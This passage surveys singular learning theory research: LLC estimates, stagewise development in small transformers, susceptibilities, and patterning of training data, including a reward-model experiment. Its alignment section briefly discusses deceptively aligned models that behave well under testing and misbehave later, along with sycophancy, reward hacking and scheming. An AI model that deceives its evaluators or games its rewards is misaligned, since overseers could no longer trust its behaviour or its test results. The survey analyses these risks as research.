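Using only the losses and λ values, the theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at $n \approx 445$. At this size, however, the smaller terms also matter. The hexagon has larger weights, which are less probable under the prior, and including this effect moves the prediction to 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each of a range of sizes, and the hexagon took over between 600 and 700. This is the cleanest test of the switching theory because the λ values were calculated exactly. However, the correction for the prior is only approximate,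 and it accounts for about a quarter of the predicted number.

Chen and colleagues also trained with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided arrangement so that runs would be likely to pass through several critical points. About a quarter of 30 runs showed a transition. In those runs, the loss dropped between plateaus whose losses matched those of known critical points, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each drop. This is the pattern of "opposing staircases" in Levine's conjecture about deep linear networks. But they never saw training move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples.

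They therefore proposed only a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: if training makes a transition, the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size $n$. Free energy calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed. In those two cases, the posterior would switch at such a small $n$ that the free energy formula is unreliable.

### Developmental interpretability

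Developmental interpretability studies a network's internal structure through the stages in which it forms, whereas most interpretability research takes a finished network and tries to work out how its parts compute its outputs. Hoogland, Murfet and two colleagues proposed this agenda in 2023, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists it as one of six research orientations. The idea is to use the LLC to detect when something changes, without knowing in advance what to look for, and then to find out what changed.

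Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. They marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly flattened, then looked for changes in each stage. One transformer was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens (words or word pieces) to later ones. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression. Each of its prompts contained examples of a random linear rule, and it had to predict the next value.

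| Model | Training steps | Change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens; starts using position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads; starts learning from context |
| Language | after 17,000 | None |
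| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns the rule from the examples in the prompt |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression | after 320,000 | None |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on the previous-token heads in the layer below, and together they form the induction circuit. Other researchers had already studied this circuit in trained models, which provided an independent way to check when it formed.

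The boundaries fell in similar places when Hoogland and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds. In the regression model, measures based on the curvature of the loss did not show the boundaries clearly. However, the evidence is weaker than the word "drives" in the paper's title suggests. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and they say a causal link remains to be shown. The estimator also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which it usually hasn't reached in the middle of training.

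The LLC also fell while the previous-token heads formed in the language model, and during the long third and fourth stages of the regression model. The standard account, in which complexity increases in exchange for lower loss, describes only rises in the LLC. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no theory yet explains why these falls happened when they did. In the regression model, the vanishing normalisation weights probably explain part of the fall, since the output no longer depends on many other parameters.

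### Telling attention heads apart

A single LLC for a whole network can't show which part is changing, so *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines it in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code.

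They applied both to the 16 heads of the same kind of language model. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves of the weight-refined LLC over training, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. In the second layer, heads with a high LLC had memorised many multigrams (common token sequences that may have gaps), while heads with a low LLC followed simple rules, such as copying or matching brackets. The two induction heads ended with almost the same weight-refined LLC, but one had a much higher LLC on code. When Wang and colleagues disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

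Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described. They measured each head's LLC on text containing only simple multigrams, generated by a one-layer transformer. Partway through training, this LLC began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads, although those heads still mattered for predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads had started passing information to the second layer, which could then handle more complex patterns.

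To test the guess, they picked a second-layer head that matches brackets and removed the contribution of the first layer's multigram heads from that head's input only. The loss on nested brackets went up, and this effect appeared at about the point in training that the LLC curves had suggested. The head did not need the first-layer heads for brackets without nesting. This is better evidence than a match between curves, because an intervention confirmed the mechanism that the LLC had suggested.

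### Grokking and reinforcement learning

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this in addition modulo a prime $p$, using a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For a typical solution, as long as the network isn't too wide, each hidden unit adds $(3p-1)/2$ to λ. The $3p$ comes from the unit's $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights, and the 1 is subtracted because the weights can be rescaled together in one way that leaves the output unchanged. With $p = 7$, a unit adds 10, barely less than the 10.5 that the same number of weights would add in a regular model. Special solutions that use fewer distinct units have a lower λ.

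Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower one. Both fit the training data, so the free energy favours the solution with the lower λ. In their experiments, LLC estimates made from the training data alone tracked the start of generalisation. But the data set doesn't grow during grokking, so the formula can't be used to predict the long delay before generalisation that makes grokking surprising. Cullen and colleagues leave that delay to be explained by the dynamics of optimisation.

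*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from reward. It replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the most reward any policy could earn and what a given policy earns, and proved that the LLC of the regret governs how a generalised posterior over policies concentrates. This suggests that agents should learn simple policies with high regret before complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld, a simulated environment made of squares, regret did fall sharply as the LLC rose. As with the toy model of superposition, though, the theorem is about a posterior, so it does not directly cover the gradient training used in the experiment.

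### Susceptibilities

The LLC shows how tightly the data constrain a component, but not which patterns in the data do so. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced susceptibilities to identify those patterns. A susceptibility measures how much the posterior average of some property of the network changes when the data shift slightly.

Suppose a small fraction $h$ of the data comes from a new source. The loss at each parameter $w$ changes by $h\,\Delta L(w)$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old data. The posterior weight of $w$ is then multiplied by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, up to normalisation, so parameters that do badly on the new source lose weight. If φ tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls. Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

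$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\,\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

The covariance is over samples from the original posterior, so the same samples can be used for every change in the data. Baker and colleagues draw them around the trained weights with SGLD, as in LLC estimation. For φ, they use the increase in loss when only one component's weights change.

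The new source can be as small as a single token $y$ following a context $x$. Each attention head then gets one number per token, from which Baker and colleagues subtract the head's average. A negative number means changes to the head that make $y$ less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, which they take as a sign that the head helps predict $y$. A positive number suggests the head suppresses $y$.

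Baker and colleagues computed these numbers in the 3-million-parameter language model and looked for the combinations of heads that explained most of the variation. The leading combination was nearly uniform across heads and separated the ends of words from their beginnings. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next combination picked out the heads of the induction circuit in all four training runs they examined. A third was loosely related to brackets. The method therefore recovered a known circuit without using prior knowledge of which heads belonged to it, but the signal made up less than 2% of the variance in either layer. They say the main limitation of their work is the quality of the posterior samples.

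In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Pythia-14M, the smallest model they studied from a family of open language models. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar values, which gave 510 clusters. Some clusters contain words that start a sentence, and others contain opening brackets in function notation such as p(n). Many contain occurrences of just one token, but the grouping also depends on context, since full stops inside decimal numbers and full stops at the ends of statements form separate clusters.

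Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The two methods work very differently, so their agreement suggests that the clusters are real. But the clusters and the features came from different models, so the agreement may partly reflect patterns in the text that any language model would learn. Gordon and colleagues also found that the clusters remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

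There is a theoretical reason to expect tokens to cluster by susceptibility. The distribution of next tokens can be written as a sum of basic patterns, and each token's susceptibility is then a weighted sum of the network's responses to those patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. But computing the patterns requires the full distribution of next tokens, which nobody has for natural text, so the link from a given cluster to a given pattern is still a hypothesis.

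In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They used susceptibilities to predict that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn, then tested the prediction by retraining. The network learned the rule faster when they retrained with more sparse grids and more slowly when they retrained with more dense grids. *Patterning* (2026) starts from a desired structure and uses susceptibilities to choose training data that should produce it.

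### An outside test on Pythia-1B

Nearly all of these language-model results come from Timaeus and its collaborators, mostly on very small networks. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran an independent test at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used only interventions on the network to identify a 26-component circuit in Pythia-1B that predicts closing brackets. Removing the part of the activations that stores the open brackets cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference.

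They then measured the geometry around all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) at all 154 published training checkpoints. Unlike earlier researchers, they kept the weights inside a region where the network's predictions barely change. The loss there is almost exactly quadratic, so its curvature determines nearly everything about the local geometry. For each component, they compared changes in geometry with changes in causal effect between neighbouring checkpoints. A component's causal effect is how much the predictions shift when it is switched off. The table gives median rank correlations, adjusted for overall loss, weight size and training step.

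| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature over the component's weights | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature tracks causal effect, but it tracks the model-wide trend almost as well, so it provides little information about any particular component. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because turning a component's output down slightly is a small version of switching it off. The count of constrained directions, which is closest in meaning to λ, is fairly specific to each component, but for the 26 circuit components its correlation was only 0.09. Their influence grew mainly along directions that the data already constrained, which raises the curvature without raising the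 count.

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler, SGLD, moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size when run with the reference software's settings. No chain stayed in the region where predictions are preserved. At the smaller step size, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, though a true LLC can't be negative. Pulling the chain back harder didn't help, because a pull strong enough to keep it within 5% of the weights' typical size made the samples reflect only the pull and not the loss.

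Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task and did not repeat the small-model experiments. Findings that rest on other evidence are unaffected. The pentagon-to-hexagon switch relied on exact λ values and a different sampler, and interventions confirmed the multigram circuit. The LLC curves are now harder to interpret. If the sampler also strayed far from the trained weights in those experiments, the curves measure how the loss responds to large random changes in the weights, not the local exponent λ.

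Such a response can still be informative. In Pythia-1B, it correlated at 0.46 with how accurately the distance to the last unmatched bracket could be read from the network's activations, and none of the local measures tracked this accuracy. But the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the response mostly reflected slow trends. Susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling, and the larger Pythia models in which Gordon and colleagues checked their clusters are about the size of the one where the sampling failed. The match with sparse autoencoders suggests that susceptibilities pick up something real, but it doesn't show that the samples stayed local.

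## Can singular learning theory help to align AI systems?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to try to do what people want it to do. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this requires a science of how training data shapes networks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers align models mainly by choosing what to train them on.
2. Patterns in the training data shape the structures that form inside a network.
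3. Those structures determine how the network behaves in situations unlike its training.
4. Two networks can do equally well on the training data and still differ inside.

If all four are true, a good test score doesn't guarantee good behaviour after release, and developers can't predict what their data will produce unless they know how data shapes structure.

### Testing the premises

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) supports the claim about developers with examples. Training a network to predict the next token produces a general language model if the text comes from the internet, and a safety-trained one if the text demonstrates good behaviour. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do mathematics if an automatic checker supplies the reward, and to give pleasing answers if a model of human preferences supplies it. This describes training fairly if "data" includes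 rewards. But in reinforcement learning the model's own actions produce much of the data, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as an open problem. Developers also use safeguards outside training, such as guardrails on a deployed model.

There is good evidence that data shapes a model's structure, but data doesn't fully determine that structure. Hoogland notes that one architecture trained on different data sets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. Li and colleagues found a counterexample when they trained transformers to judge whether bracket sequences were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just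 comparing the two counts. Some networks learned to check nesting and others learned to count, depending on architecture, regularisation and random initial weights.

The same experiment shows that networks with equal training scores can differ internally. But testing the networks on the left-out sequences revealed the difference, so the example only shows that tests resembling the training data are not enough. Hoogland's main worry is a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well during training and testing but misbehaves later, so ordinary tests might never expose it.

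The premise about structure and behaviour is almost true by definition, because a network's weights determine how it responds to every input. It is useful only if researchers can measure structures that predict behaviour. The bracket networks don't test this, because researchers worked out which rule each network had learned from its behaviour.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue from the free energy formula that a Bayesian learner with too little data can learn a simpler behaviour than the intended one, even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it has the lowest possible loss. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that usually lies in a corner might learn to go to the corner. They expect the intended behaviour to be the more complex one, because human values contain many exceptions and edge cases.

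Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that gradient descent can find simpler solutions before more complex ones. Transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in the prompt first approached a solution with a low LLC and then moved to one with a higher LLC, as the theory would suggest. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. A bias towards simplicity can therefore help or hurt, depending on which behaviour is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure whether behaviour that follows human values is simpler than the alternatives.

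### How patterning works

Patterning is an attempt to turn this argument into a method. It starts from susceptibilities, the responses of a network's properties to small shifts in the data. Put them in a matrix χ with one row for each property and one column for each training example. If $dh$ is a small change in the weights of the examples, the properties change, up to a constant factor, by

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

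Patterning solves this equation in reverse. One chooses the desired change $d\mu$ and computes

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many different reweightings would have the same effect. The pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose there is one property and three examples, with susceptibilities 3, −1 and −2. To raise the property by 1, the formula changes the weights by 3/14, −1/14 and −2/14. The total effect is (9 + 1 + 4)/14 = 1, and the changes add up to zero, so the total amount of data stays the same. If the susceptibilities were ten times smaller, the weights would have to change ten times as much, and the linear approximation might fail. If they were all zero, no reweighting would work.

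The formula applies to any Bayesian posterior, singular or not, and is closely related to influence functions, an older way of estimating how individual training examples affect a model. So if patterning works, that alone is not strong evidence for singular learning theory.

### Patterning in small models

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens that engage the circuit most strongly, multiplied the training loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and were stronger. Models trained at 4 often had three induction heads, while those trained with the unchanged loss usually had one.

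So the method found the right tokens, but most of them complete a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and a simple search for repeats might have found many of the same ones. Wang and Murfet did not compare the two methods. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

The bracket task was a harder test because the aim was to choose between two complete algorithms. Both fit the training data perfectly, so in theory the LLC should decide between them. Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training sequences affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

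- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of them should raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
- "Almost equal" sequences have counts that differ by two, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. More of them should raise the LLC of the counting rule.

Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so the labels were consistent with either rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the left-out sequences, which a network classifies correctly if it checks nesting but not if it counts.

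| Training data | Mean accuracy on left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. The LLC of networks that checked nesting had gone up, as predicted, while that of networks that counted had barely changed. The "almost equal" sequences also moved the results in the intended direction, but contrary to the prediction, the LLC fell for both rules, and fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

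For alignment, the second result matters more. The method fully succeeded only in producing the cruder rule. It partly succeeded in producing the better rule, but for a reason nobody had predicted. Wang and Murfet knew the method had worked because they could test the networks on the left-out sequences, but developers worried about deception may not have a test like that.

### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

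In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as preferred. In open data sets the preferred answer is the longer one 56–63% of the time, and reward models learn a strong preference for length from this mild imbalance.

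The benchmark RM-Bench measures such biases by presenting right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer has it in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. Wang and colleagues aimed to raise the reward model's loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. They used patterning to compute a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A second version used 15 losses, one for each combination of the three difficulty levels and five kinds of question.

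| Accuracy (%), mean of five runs | Original data | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three losses, accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard, where style misleads, and fell 14.0 points on Easy, where style helps. The gap between the two shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly, so the model did not get better at judging content. The effect also varied by subject, with Hard accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on code.

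Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked far worse, so the susceptibilities contained information beyond length. Other methods are competitive. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with a different model. It needs no training, whereas patterning took about 2,000 GPU-hours just to compute the susceptibilities. Collecting more data can also do much better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with a set of 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5% on Hard and 97.6% on Easy. Patterning is most useful when developers have to work with the data they already have.

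Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench, used scores on that benchmark to choose a target and a strength, and then reported accuracy on the same prompts. The reward model never trained on those prompts, so it couldn't memorise the answers, but the weights could still be fitted to peculiarities of the benchmark. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but they also consulted it when choosing the target, and they acknowledge that it is not a held-out test. Setting the target with half of RM-Bench and testing on the other half would have given a less biased estimate of the gain.

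The weights transferred well to other models in the Gemma 2 family. Wang and colleagues retrained the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions without computing new susceptibilities, and their scores on Hard rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, gained only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Developers might therefore be able to compute weights on a small model and use them for a larger one in the same family. These tests also used RM-Bench, so they don't show whether the gains extend to new questions.

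The three-loss version had one serious side effect, on RM-Bench questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is to answer these questions, but accuracy on their Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for similar cases and found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained.

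This is good evidence that people can find out why an intervention went wrong by inspecting the weights. It also shows how easily a simple target can do harm, since none of the three numbers concerned refusals. The fifteen-loss version largely avoided this problem but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

In both versions the change in the data was far too large for the linear approximation to be reliable. Wang and colleagues say the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding.

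### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and about $145,000, mostly from a grant through the funding platform Manifund. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had set the research agenda and later left a tenured post to lead the research full-time. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It said then that its results had not yet shown a benefit for safety, and that it aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The reward-model paper came out about a year and a half later and used models from 2024.

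In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to form Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Its only funder so far is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which granted it $160 million. Resolution receives $52 million of this only if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. It also plans to spend the money on research outside singular learning theory, including game theory and scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge.

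One reason for the merger is that Resolution thinks singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but can't determine what behaviour to aim for. Resolution hopes that scalable oversight will do that.

### Doubts about relevance

The original plan was to watch for phase transitions. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) hoped to detect dangerous structures as they formed, and then prevent them or stop training. They noted that this could fail if most structure forms gradually, or if transitions are too frequent to sort through, involve too much of the network at once, or produce structures that nobody can piece together into a picture of the whole.

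Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the agenda for the forum LessWrong, called it one of the most interesting in AI alignment and described her reservations as minor. Kosoy would focus on generalisation instead of phase transitions, because alignment methods have to keep working in new situations. Kosoy also named two missing pieces: a link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. These gaps also limit the theory's explanation of generalisation, so they seem more than minor for anyone who wants guarantees about a trained system. Hoogland, who acknowledges the first gap, proposes using the Bayesian theory to make predictions and checking them on real networks, which is reasonable, although each check covers only the cases tested.

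A more basic doubt is whether the field needs theory at all, since developers have made AI systems useful largely by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that trial and error becomes dangerous when a technology moves into extreme conditions, and they give steam engines as an example. Hoogland describes an 1817 boiler explosion in Norwich that killed ten people and led to a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics was developed. This history supports a need for theory in the long run, but it also shows that engineers could improve safety without it. The opposite objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models, but they concede that the level of understanding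 needed for safety may still be out of reach.

Style bias is also much easier to address than deception or dangerous goals. Wang and colleagues could specify style bias because RM-Bench varies style while holding content fixed. They expect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) to be harder to specify, because both are mixed up with signs of real quality. A deceptive model could also behave well on a benchmark meant to expose its deception. Wang and colleagues tested only the reward model, so it is unknown whether a chatbot trained with it would behave better.

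Wang and colleagues defend style bias as a first test because researchers who can't control it have little reason to expect to control anything more important. They are right, but passing the test is little evidence that researchers can handle the harder cases. *Patterning* suggests that developers could specify honesty by requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. Taken literally, this would be a poor target, because an honest assistant needs to recognise deception, for example to warn someone about a scam.

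Finally, there may not be much time. Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and its main answer is to have AI systems do much of the research. It argues that theory makes this safer, because researchers can catch more false progress by checking ideas against both proofs and experiments. AI systems can already prove hard theorems and run experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones matter for alignment, and mistakes in that judgement are hard to detect. Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming.
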